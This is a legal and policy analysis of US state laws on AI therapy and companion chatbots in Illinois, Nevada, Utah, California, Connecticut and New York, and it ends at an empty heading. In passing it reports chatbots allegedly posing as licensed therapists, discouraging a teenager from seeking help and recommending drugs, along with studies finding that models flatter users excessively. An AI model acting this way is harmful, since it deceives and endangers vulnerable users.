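A therapist who harms a client can lose their license and face a malpractice suit. Bob Morgan, who sponsored the Illinois bill, objected to "unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability," according to the Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy*. Kyle Hillman, who lobbies for social workers and worked on both the Illinois and Nevada bills, told Axios that the state would quickly shut down a corner shop whose owner started claiming to be a clinical social worker.

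The California committee cites a lawsuit alleging that a Character.AI chatbot told Sewell Setzer it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. The Texas family's suit alleges that a fictional psychologist character suggested to their son that his whole childhood had been stolen from him. These cases support a ban on impersonating professionals, which Nevada's first test would provide. To justify banning AI therapy itself, supporters also need evidence that chatbots do it badly even when they don't pose as professionals.

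The Daily Herald describes a Berkeley study in which a chatbot recommended methamphetamine to a hypothetical addict, and a Stanford study in which many chatbots responded inappropriately to mental health problems. In a survey cited by the California committee, half of psychiatrists and over 70% of counselors worried that AI would worsen mental health overall, although they aren't neutral, since AI competes with them.

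### The case against

Nearly half of American adults with mental health needs report obstacles to care such as cost, stigma and a shortage of providers, according to the same committee. If an app helps someone who would otherwise get no care, it should be compared with no care rather than with a good therapist. The committee cites a two-week study of 70 college students in which Woebot's users became less depressed and anxious, and Therabot's users improved more in a trial than people on a waiting list. ClearHealthCosts (2026) describes a study with New York University researchers in which Slingshot reported that anxiety, depression and loneliness improved among 300 Ash users, though the company has an obvious interest in that result.

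Illinois's ban doesn't match the evidence well. It clearly covers specialized products, which provide most of the evidence of benefit, but much of the evidence of harm concerns general models and companion characters, whose legal status is uncertain unless they pose as therapists. If Ash's former users in Illinois now confide in ChatGPT instead, the law may have made them less safe. Nobody seems to have measured how many switched to a general chatbot, found a therapist, or stopped seeking help.

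Hillman rejects the argument that a shortage of therapists justifies using chatbots. He told the Associated Press that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that it is "such a privileged position" to offer a bot to people with serious illness because there aren't enough professionals. This is a fair objection to using chatbots for people in crisis, but it is much less persuasive for someone with mild anxiety, who might benefit from an app and whom the Illinois law treats the same way.

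Therabot's Nicholas Jacobson raises the more practical objection that Illinois gives developers no clear way to show that a product is safe and effective. The Act has no exception even for a chatbot that the FDA has authorized. The version of California's vetoed bill that the committee analyzed would have let an FDA-approved system talk to patients. That seems a better design, because it keeps out untested products but would allow a chatbot that passes testing.

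Rinehart suspects another motive, since the state's press release lists protecting mental health providers' jobs among the law's benefits. He also thinks the ban may be open to a First Amendment challenge, because therapy is mostly talking and a court might treat the law as a restriction on speech. The job protection is a reason to be suspicious of a ban that stays in place whatever the evidence shows, though it doesn't mean the law is bad for patients.

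### The three products in three states

| Product | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach app | Probably banned, unless it counts as self-help | Banned if its maker programmed it to treat anxiety disorders or implies that it can | Legal, probably with duties |
| Assistant | Disputed | Probably unaffected | Legal, arguably with duties |
| Persona app | Unaffected, unless a character offers therapy | Unaffected, unless a character claims to be a therapist or its maker programmed it to act as one | Legal, with duties if users would reasonably expect help with a mental health condition |

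Calling the coach app a wellness product may keep it outside FDA oversight, but the label protects it much less under these state laws. Its operator sells it to anxious people, so it is hard to deny that the app is meant to improve their mental health. In Illinois the operator would have to present it as self-help. In Nevada the app could probably offer breathing exercises but not a course of treatment for panic disorder. In Utah it avoids the law's duties only if its output is scripted.

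The persona app runs on the same model as the assistant, but a single character can change the app's legal position. If the operator adds "Dr. Maya, your psychologist," the operator violates Nevada's rule on claims and probably Illinois's ban. If a user creates Dr. Maya, responsibility is harder to assign. Nevada's rule covers statements that a provider knowingly causes its system to make, and an operator might not know about one character among millions until somebody complains.

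## California's companion chatbot laws

California regulates companion chatbots directly, while the licensing laws in Illinois and Nevada apply to a companion app only if one of its characters acts as a therapist. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by what it can do for a user, regardless of how its operator advertises it, so it very probably covers ChatGPT. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which keeps the definition but imposes much heavier duties on operators that allow children to use their chatbots.

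### SB 243's definition

CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces the final text of the law. To be a companion chatbot, an AI system must have a "natural language interface" that people can talk or type to in ordinary language. It must also give "adaptive, human-like responses," unlike a bot that sends everyone the same scripted messages, and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs." This includes having "anthropomorphic features," such as a name or expressions of sympathy, and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions," as a chatbot with a memory can.

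The most important phrase is "capable of meeting a user's social needs." Because "capable of" refers only to what a chatbot could do, nobody has to show that the operator meant it to be a friend or that anyone has used it as one. "A user's" is singular, so on a literal reading, a chatbot that could meet one person's social needs might be covered. The statute doesn't define "social needs." Company and affection surely count, but it is less clear whether a chatbot meets a social need when it helps a shy student answer a party invitation.

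The word "including" is also ambiguous, because it could introduce either examples or requirements. If memory is only an example, a chatbot without it could still be a companion, but if memory is required, an operator could leave the category by removing it. *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong's (2026) analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, treats memory as a requirement. On their reading, the definition covers a system designed for something else if it can recall past conversations and meet social needs when a user prompts it to.

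ChatGPT can be both a general-purpose assistant and a companion, as OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment suggest. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that general-purpose models "such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots," since many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter people. Two weeks earlier the Assembly Committee on Judiciary had described companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support. The privacy committee's description fits the statute better, because the statute's definition doesn't mention marketing. A court could still disagree, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) predicts continuing uncertainty about general-purpose products.

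### The three exclusions

SB 243 excludes a bot "used only for customer service," business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. ChatGPT does not qualify because of the word "only," even though people mostly use it for practical tasks. A more specialized product, such as a tool for analyzing documents, could also lose its exclusion if people began confiding in it, because they would no longer be using it only for productivity.

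The second exclusion is for video game characters whose replies are limited to the game and who cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. It covers a wizard who sells potions from a script, but not one who runs on a general model and will talk about a player's divorce.

The third exclusion is for stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir a user's emotions. An old smart speaker that sets timers qualifies, but the same speaker with a modern chatbot and a memory may not. As manufacturers put general models into games and speakers, more of these products will legally count as companions, even though nobody sells them that way.

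The exclusions are also evidence that the main definition covers more than products sold as friends. If it covered only those products, the legislature would not have needed to exclude customer service bots.

SB 243's duties are fairly light. An operator must publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits and a ban on unpredictable rewards, which can make a product habit-forming. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger," according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of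 AI*. Because the duties are light, OpenAI would lose little by following them even if it thought ChatGPT was not a companion.

### AB 1064 and the veto

In the same year, Steyer's group sponsored a stricter bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064. The April 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064* (2025), would have created a state board to grade AI products for children by risk. The board would have had to grade a companion chatbot as prohibited if it could foreseeably attempt therapy with a child, cause a harmful attachment, or manipulate the child into harmful behavior. That version's definition of a companion depended on whether people were meant to use the product to meet social needs, or foreseeably would.

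According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the simpler version of AB 1064 that reached Newsom would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or other listed harms. SB 243 uses capability only to decide which products the law covers, while AB 1064 also used it to decide which of those products could be offered to minors.

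Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, the month he signed SB 243. He called the interactions AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent," but thought the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to work with the legislature on a new bill that built on SB 243.

His worry was reasonable. A developer can train a language model to refuse to encourage self-harm and make failures rare, but it can't show that the model will never fail in a long conversation with a determined teenager. Supporters of the bill could reply that a company that can't rule out such a failure shouldn't offer the product to children. That argument is strong for an app that sells artificial romance but weaker for an assistant that millions of children use for homework.

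### Connecticut's version of the test

Connecticut enacted a similar test in 2026. The test is part of SB 5, a bundle of AI laws that also covers hiring software, social media and whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026). The companion rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

Connecticut's definition is much broader than California's. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) explains that an "AI companion" is any AI model that communicates in natural language and simulates human conversation, with exclusions for business uses. The model doesn't need memory or the ability to meet social needs, so the law firm thinks the definition covers every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. An operator may not provide an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of any of eight things.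 The right-hand column gives a rough judgement of how a general assistant would do on each.

| What the chatbot must not be capable of | Could a general assistant pass? |
|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating, or illegal drinking or drug use | Doubtful, since training makes this rare but not impossible |
| Offering mental health services | Doubtful, if advice on managing panic attacks counts as a service |
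| Discouraging the user from seeking professional help or telling an adult | Doubtful, since Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT did something like this |
| Encouraging harm to others or any illegal activity | Doubtful, since "any" includes trivial offenses |
| Romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction | Doubtful, if a persistent user can talk the model into role-play |
| Putting validation of the user ahead of facts or safety | Almost certainly not |
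| Rewarding the user on an unpredictable schedule to maximize time spent | Yes, if the operator doesn't build such a system |
| Optimizing engagement in ways that override the other seven rules | Probably, for the same reason |

An operator controls the design decisions in the last two rows, but can only reduce the likelihood that a model will write the things described in the other rows. The row on validation is the hardest to pass because all eleven leading models in the *Science* study of flattery endorsed users' actions more often than people did.

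A court could soften the test by holding that a failure is "reasonably foreseeable" only if it might happen in ordinary use despite good safeguards. A chatbot might still fail this softer test. The updated GPT-5 failed in 3% of OpenAI's test conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI made those conversations deliberately hard, but with millions of teenage users, some failures are foreseeable on almost any reading. The test also discourages careful evaluation, because a company that searches thoroughly for failures gives its opponents evidence that it foresaw them.

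No current general model seems likely to pass a strict version of the test. A scripted bot could, if its script didn't offer mental health services. DLA Piper concludes that the law may effectively ban providing chatbots to minors in Connecticut, which is what Newsom feared in California. Operators are safe if they have "reasonably determined" that a user is an adult, so the easiest way to comply is to check ages and turn children away. The attorney general can seek penalties, and users or their parents can sue for punitive damages.

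### From ballot measure to Adam's Law

After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI each prepared a ballot measure on chatbots and children. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, so the merger of the two proposals in January 2026 was a surprise. By Common Sense Media's (2026) description, the joint measure would have required age checks and parental controls, and banned advertising aimed at children, simulated romance, and manipulation through emotional dependency.

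Other child safety groups disliked both the measure and the idea of OpenAI helping to write its own rules. One of them, Children Now, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. The two sponsors halted the effort, but lawmakers used its framework for SB 1119. Newsom signed the bill, officially called Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026.

The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, adopts SB 243's definition word for word. It excludes colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff. Every other operator must find out users' ages or treat everyone as a child. For apps, the phone's operating system will supply an age bracket. For websites, the operator must use another reasonable method, and Eichen and Leong report that under the state's proposed regulations, asking users their age does not qualify.

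An operator that bars children has to do little more than check ages and publish a description of how it does so. This is the exemption that Anthropic negotiated, and it is only partial. An operator that allows children has many more duties, most of which begin on July 1, 2027:

- Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risk of physical, financial, psychological, privacy and discrimination harms to children, and reasonably reduce the risks it finds.
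- By default, it must turn off memory and push notifications, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. There is some leeway on memory for users aged 16 and 17.
- If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.
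- It must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing a long list of things to a child. They include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively.
- It must pay for an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

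The list of forbidden behavior also includes trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. An authorized therapy chatbot could therefore treat teenagers in California, while ChatGPT would have to avoid doing so.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress. SB 243's rules for users of all ages, including its suicide protocol, remain in force.

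Lawmakers changed the bill considerably over the summer:

| Subject | Version of June 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed release |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Access to audit results | Reports go to the attorney general, who publishes yearly findings and gives researchers data | Operators publish summaries, and the attorney general can request a full report for cause |
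| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context" |
| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off by default at all times |
| Punitive damages | Available | Removed |

Most of these changes favor operators, though the notification change doesn't. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that lawmakers also narrowed families' right to sue a few days before the final vote, and that it's unclear whether Altman influenced the changes.

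### Why OpenAI supported it and others objected

OpenAI said that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools," as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Access was probably the main attraction, because a law like Connecticut's might have forced OpenAI to turn teenagers away, whereas Adam's Law lets it keep them if it takes precautions. OpenAI had already built some of those precautions, such as linked parental accounts and an option to turn off memory, so complying may cost it less than it costs a smaller rival. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI's Ann O’Leary praised the bill for preserving access to products like ChatGPT for Teens, but also looked forward to opportunities to "improve key provisions."

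This was a reversal for the company. In 2025 it had argued that separate state laws would cause confusion and had supported efforts in Congress to block them, according to Forlini. O'Leary now expects Adam's Law to set the standard for young people's safety.

Trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June version unless lawmakers amended it. They argued that children differ too much for a company to predict what would cause severe psychological harm to a "reasonable child," and that the ban on diagnosing or treating didn't separate harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant conversation. Both provisions remained. The groups called the definition of "sycophantic" subjective and asked for rules on specific conduct instead. A startup group said that audits and yearly assessments would burden small companies disproportionately. The revenue exemption and longer intervals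 partly address that concern.

TechNet, another trade group, objected to combining such detailed rules with a definition that covers general-purpose AI. It argued that time limits appropriate for an artificial friend don't suit a 17-year-old using a productivity assistant for schoolwork.

Some child safety groups wanted the bill to go further. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective would support it only if it drew on a New York bill that built on AB 1064's approach. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. The final law bans simulated romance and claims of a special relationship, but still allows a chatbot to act like a friend. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the protections to cover adults too.

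### Does "reasonable measures" solve scope creep?

An operator can't escape a broad definition by changing an advertisement. It would have to change the product by removing the memory or the human-like manner. But a broad definition also covers a great deal of activity that has nothing to do with companionship.

A duty to take reasonable measures deals with much of this problem because it requires little from operators of low-risk products. The operator of a friendly math tutor might satisfy the rule on romance with a line of instructions and some testing, while a character app's operator would have to do far more. An occasional failure also doesn't automatically break the law if the operator has worked hard to prevent it, whereas under Connecticut's test a foreseeable failure is enough for a violation.

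Adam's Law also has duties that don't adjust to the risk, and for these TechNet's complaint is justified. The two-hour limit stops a student writing an essay as well as one talking to a chatbot boyfriend, and if no parent has linked an account, nobody can lift it. Adults who only want help with spreadsheets have to go through age checks or accept a child's protections.

Some evidence does support a time limit that applies regardless of topic, though. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, heavy use was a more consistent warning sign than personal conversation, but it was not proven to cause harm. This modestly supports having some limit but doesn't establish that two hours is the right one.

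"Reasonable" is also vague, and operators won't know how much flattery is disproportionate until a court decides a case. A cautious company can avoid the uncertainty by barring children, as Character.AI and Anthropic already do. If many others do the same, minors could have only a few large assistants left to use, even though Newsom signed the law to keep AI available to them.

California's combination seems better than both Connecticut's and a narrow definition that leaves out ChatGPT. Its fixed limits are the weak part. Lawmakers could relax them for a study mode that declines personal conversation, but someone would then have to check that it does.

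### The three products in California and Connecticut

The persona app clearly meets California's definition of a companion chatbot. Both California laws apply to whoever makes the companion available to users, so for this app the operator has the duties and the developer that licensed out the model has none. If the operator admits children, it must turn off the character's memory by default and try to stop the character from claiming a special bond or encouraging emotional reliance. These restrictions would remove most of what the app sells, so the operator would probably bar children.

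The assistant is very probably covered too, since it has a memory and many people find companionship in it. Its developer is also its operator, so it must apply the rules for minors to all of a minor's conversations with the assistant, including those about chemistry.

Whether the definition covers the coach app is less certain. The "wellness" label doesn't exclude it, but its operator could argue that managing anxiety isn't a social need, particularly if the app keeps no memory of its users. If the definition does cover the app, the ban on treating children would be a serious problem, because the FDA doesn't regulate the app as a device. The operator could then admit teenagers only if the coaching stopped short of treatment.

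In Connecticut, all three count as AI companions even if they have no memory. The coach app would have the most trouble there, since a court could easily find that it offers mental health services. Connecticut exempts a chatbot that a licensed professional uses with a patient, but only if independent, peer-reviewed clinical trials show that the chatbot is safe and effective.

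## New York's two laws on AI companions

California's 2026 law kept the state's existing definition of a companion and added duties, while New York wrote a new and much broader definition. New York's first companion law, article 47 of the General Business Law, covers products that behave like a companion in three specific ways. Its second, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, covers nearly every chatbot built on generative AI and bans twelve kinds of feature for users under 18. Neither law depends on how powerful a model is, which New York deals with separately in its RAISE Act.

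### Three behaviors joined by "and"

Article 47 grew out of two bills by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez. The legislature put parts of both into the 2025 state budget, according to Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*. The law took effect on November 5, 2025. Its definition, in the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), covers AI designed to simulate a lasting human or human-like relationship, whether romantic or platonic, by doing three things:

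- Remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged.
- Asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.
- Keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Because "and" joins the three behaviors, a company can take its product out of the category by removing any one of them. The emotional questions are the easiest to remove. An operator could instruct its character never to raise the user's feelings first. If a user wrote "I had a terrible day," the character could still ask what happened and how it felt, since those questions respond directly to the user. Many users would hardly notice this change, but removing the memory would make the companion much worse, because it would forget the user between conversations.

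The operator might not have a strong reason to leave the category, because the law's duties are light. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a companion to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The penalty can reach $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. If the operator did leave the category, it would no longer have to maintain the crisis protocol, which is probably the most useful part of the law.

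It is unclear whether article 47 covers ChatGPT. ChatGPT has a memory and will discuss personal matters for hours, but OpenAI could deny that it designed the product to simulate a relationship or to ask about feelings unprompted. The law also excludes a system that is "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This exclusion is much broader than California's, which requires that people use the product only for such purposes. A general assistant that its developer advertises mainly for work therefore has a good chance of being excluded in New York, even if many people confide in it.

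### From defining a product to banning features

S9051B closes these loopholes by defining a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). A product can qualify without memory, warmth or personality. Most of the twelve state companion laws that Tobey and colleagues compare cover only bots with human-like traits, so New York's new definition is unusually broad. Despite the word "companion," in practice it resembles the definitions in bills that cover all chatbots.

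The new law also covers anything that meets article 47's three-part test, but it replaces article 47's exclusions with its own exemptions for customer service and for efficiency, research or technical assistance. These apply only if the operator offers the chatbot solely for that purpose and the chatbot is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose." Advertising a chatbot for an exempt purpose is therefore no longer enough. A coding assistant that will also explain the French Revolution doesn't qualify, and neither does a hotel's concierge bot if a guest can get it to talk about a divorce. Systems that a business uses internally are exempt even if they can respond on other topics.

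The operator of a covered chatbot may not provide any of these features to a minor:

1. Output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, including as a fictional character.
2. Output implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure.
3. Output framed as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal.
4. Flattery or sycophancy.
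5. Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions.
6. Use of health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.
7. Deception of minors about the fact that it is a machine without feelings.
8. Any other feature that the attorney general identifies, by regulation, as simulating a relationship or deceiving minors.
9. Promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse, or help with any of these.
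10. Encouragement to keep conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help.
11. Output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails.
12. Sexually explicit material.

New York now forbids, for minors, two of the behaviors that define a companion in article 47, memory and unprompted emotional questions. An operator that stops its character from asking about feelings may no longer be covered by article 47. Under S9051B, an operator that makes the same change for minors has complied with one rule and still has to follow the others. Regulating features therefore makes it much harder for companies to avoid the law by falling outside a definition, and nobody has to decide whether ChatGPT is "really" a companion. But the rules also cover a great many products that have nothing to do with companionship.

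S9051B still allows adults to use all these features, but only after the operator has checked their age. Until then, every user gets the version for minors. A user's own statement of age isn't enough unless the user says they are a minor. Operators must offer more than one way to verify age, including at least one that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must immediately delete the information they collect for the check, with narrow exceptions.

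### How the bill changed

Gonzalez introduced the bill on January 27, 2026, after developing it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. That version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from using "I," "my" or "me" for themselves when talking to minors. It listed these pronouns among the ways a chatbot can simulate companionship, presumably because "I" suggests that somebody is there.

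Lawmakers amended the bill twice. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026) made the largest changes, and the final version followed on June 1.

| Subject | January version | S9051A | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for covered products | "Advanced chatbot" | "Advanced chatbot" | "Covered AI companion" |
| "I," "my" and "me" | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Flattery | Banned if put ahead of the user's safety | Banned | Banned |
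| Opinions, memory and emotional questions | Banned as examples of simulated companionship | Banned in their own right | Banned in their own right |
| Lawsuits by injured users | Allowed, with punitive damages | Removed | Removed |
| Developers named as responsible parties | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research and technical tools | Covered | Covered | Exempt if they can't discuss anything else |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

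In a May 9 memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, had attacked several of the January provisions. It pointed out that the pronoun ban would have stopped a shopping assistant from telling a teenager "I found three options for you." It also wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law, and objected to holding model developers responsible for products they don't control. The amended texts dropped all three provisions. The council may have had some influence, but the texts include no reasons for the changes, and anyone who had used a chatbot could easily have seen the problem with the pronoun ban.

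The council lost on most of its other points, and the bill became stricter on flattery. The January version banned flattery only if the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, so it would have allowed praise for a mediocre poem. The signed law doesn't have that limit. Lawmakers also removed the heading that tied opinions and memory to simulated companionship. A court might have used that heading to excuse output that didn't simulate a relationship.

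### The peanut allergy

*Back in the Chat*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, tests the memory rule with an example that Brinsa (2026) summarizes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. A child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and the next day asks it about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The allergy concerns the child's health, the chatbot learned of it from the child, and more than twelve hours have passed. If the chatbot warns the child *because of* the allergy, it uses the kind of information that the rule prohibits it from using. The rule has no exception for safety, so it isn't clear that the warning's protective purpose would make it legal.

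If the child had come back after ten minutes and opened a new chat, the warning might still break the rule, because the chatbot would be using information from a previous session. The law doesn't define a session. Davis Polk's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that article 47 similarly doesn't specify when one interaction ends and the next begins. Keeping every user in one continuous conversation would help an operator avoid the problem for only twelve hours.

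The chatbot could protect the child within the rule by mentioning peanuts to everyone who asks about that candy bar, or by asking about allergies each time. A parent might also be able to enter the allergy in the account settings, since the rule covers only information "acquired from the user." Brinsa notes that the rule restricts using information rather than storing it.

A harder case is a child who tells an assistant on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks a question that would alarm only someone who knew this. S9051B leaves article 47 in force, so the operator of a companion could argue that its suicide protocol permits, or even requires, using what she said on Monday. The operator of a general assistant outside article 47 can't make that argument. The legislature can't have wanted this result, and it could easily have written an exception for preventing physical harm. The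 attorney general or a court may well read the rule more sensibly.

The rule has a serious purpose. Memory for personal details is one of the features that Adam Raine's parents blame for his dependence on ChatGPT, and it is a large part of why a chatbot can feel like someone who knows you. The legislature could have banned only manipulative uses of memory, but then regulators would have had to judge each use. A fixed limit is much easier to check, and operators can build it into their software because they control which stored facts reach the model.

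### Praise and "at any point"

Operators have much less control over flattery. The Future of Privacy Forum's example, again in Brinsa's account, is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or prohibited flattery, and the law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. Asking whether praise is deserved works for a student's proof, which can be checked, but not for a child who has just confided something painful, because there is no correct amount of praise for confiding.

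The clearer problem with the sentence is that a chatbot that says it is proud is claiming a human emotion. It could instead say "Telling someone was a good step," which gives the child similar support without the pretended feeling, although an aggressive prosecutor might call it a personal opinion. The Business Council's example, a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer," also looks like an opinion, and could be flattery if the answer was poor. Chatbots can legally say "I" again, but the words that follow it could still break the law.

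Other rules apply to ordinary teaching. A program that calls itself "your tutor" may imply a professional relationship. A history program that speaks as Abraham Lincoln seems to present itself as a human character. Brinsa suggests that even acknowledging that an assignment is frustrating might be a problem if the student never mentioned frustration.

This matters more because the law covers features that do these things "at any point" during an interaction. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is uncertain whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. On a strict reading, it could. Suppose an assistant sends New York teenagers a million replies a day, and one in 100,000 contains forbidden flattery. Even at that very low failure rate, it would send ten such replies a day. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, so the operator could face up to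 $250,000 a day if each counted as a separate violation. The law doesn't specify whether to count violations by reply, by child or by feature.

A more lenient reading relies on the word "features." The law bans "design features" that generate certain outputs, and a rare sentence that the operator trained the model to avoid is hardly a design feature. "At any point" might then mean only that the ban still applies to a feature that first appears three hours into a conversation. This seems the better reading, and it has a sensible purpose, since Adam Raine's conversations grew more dangerous over months. But a cautious operator can't rely on a court adopting it. New York's law has no equivalent of California's "reasonable measures" standard, so careful training and testing are no defense. It also doesn't give operators a chance to fix a problem before facing penalties, as the Business Council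 complained.

### Supporters and critics

The bill passed the Senate unanimously in June, according to Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, reports that more than 20 organizations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed it. The group stressed that the bill was written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates." In California, by contrast, OpenAI helped shape the framework for Adam's Law.

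Supporters argue that the danger lies in the simulated relationship itself. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo discusses chatbots that act sad when children leave them, so that the children feel guilty and stay. A rule that only required such chatbots to disclose that they were artificial would still allow this tactic. After the signing, Matthew and Maria Raine said that the loss of their son "did not need to happen." James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who had thought California's SB 243 too weak, called New York's law "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country," as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

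Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed and warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The Business Council predicted that the January version would "effectively ban minors" from tools it considered increasingly essential. It thought poorer students would lose most, because some use AI in place of a private tutor. The signed law still has no exemption for education. The think tank ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) advises against several things New York has now done, including requiring age checks for all users, restricting content and making a scapegoat of sycophancy.

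The council also argued that a chatbot that clearly discloses it is an AI should not be liable, because it deceives nobody. This is unpersuasive because people can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, so a disclosure defense would excuse much of the conduct the law is aimed at. The council had a stronger case when it asked the state to wait and see how article 47 worked. Article 47 had been in force for only about six months, and its narrow definition might have been enough for dedicated companion apps. But it probably would not have done much about ChatGPT, the product in the case the law's supporters cite most.

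Whether minors will lose access depends largely on how "at any point" is interpreted. If an operator is liable for every unintended compliment, it would have good reason to turn minors away. If only deliberate features count, a general assistant could offer teenagers a plainer version that helps with subjects such as chemistry but has no opinions and doesn't remember what they confide from one day to the next. Some teenagers would be worse off with that version, but they would still have access to an assistant.

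### The free speech argument

Tech:NYC also argues that the law's vague language raises concerns under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to regulate speech. This argument combines two objections. The first is that the state is telling companies what their products may express, since whether a chatbot has broken the rule on opinions depends entirely on the content of its reply. The second is that companies can't tell what the law forbids, so they will suppress lawful conversation to be safe. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which in her view leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

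Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Judge Conway left the question open in the Character.AI case, which settled before she had to answer it, and her ruling doesn't bind New York courts. If another judge does treat the output as speech, protecting children may not be enough to justify restricting it. The US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). New York could reply that a game shows much the same scenes to every player, whereas a chatbot that tells a lonely boy it misses him is a company's product manipulating a particular customer.

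A court would probably not reach the same result on all twelve forbidden features. The bans on posing as a human and on deceiving minors resemble ordinary consumer protection. The memory rule restricts what a company does with personal data, so the state can defend it as a privacy rule. The ban on personal opinions is the most vulnerable to challenge, because it applies to harmless views about novels as well as harmful ones about dieting. The law has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. The attorney general can issue regulations that define "flattery" or "session", which would weaken the objection that the law is vague, but can also add new forbidden features, which makes the law less predictable.

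A week after the signing, Brinsa still described a lawsuit over the law as a possibility, and advised companies not to base their release decisions on the chance of one.

### The three products in New York

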